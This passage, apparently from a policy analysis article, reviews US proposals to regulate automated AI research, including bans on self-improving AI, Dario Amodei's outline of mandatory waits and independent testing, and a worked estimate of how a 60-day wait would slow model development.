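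Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act targets automated research more directly. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*. The start-up's agent trains small models for customers and doesn't improve itself, so whether such a law covered it would depend on how the law defined self-improvement.

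On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would slow this process without banning it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he proposed risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with government power to block a model, and outside evaluators inside the companies. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

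A fixed wait would slow research more as research got faster. Suppose a company needs 150 days to build each generation and can't start on the next until the wait is over. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days and slow progress by 29 percent. If automation cut the work to 30 days, the same wait would slow progress by two thirds. In practice the company could keep working with its older models during the wait, so the effect would be smaller. The rule would also need a definition of a new model that companies couldn't avoid by releasing many small updates.

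Casar replied that slowing down is not enough and that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The Trump administration opposes even much milder restrictions. Its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned that regulation would let China overtake the United States.

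The argument about China is a serious objection to a long pause by the United States alone, and the Sanders–Casar bill tries to answer it by calling for international agreements. The objection is weaker against a wait of two or three months, although these waits would add up over several generations. Both versions of the bill remain in committee, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January 2027.
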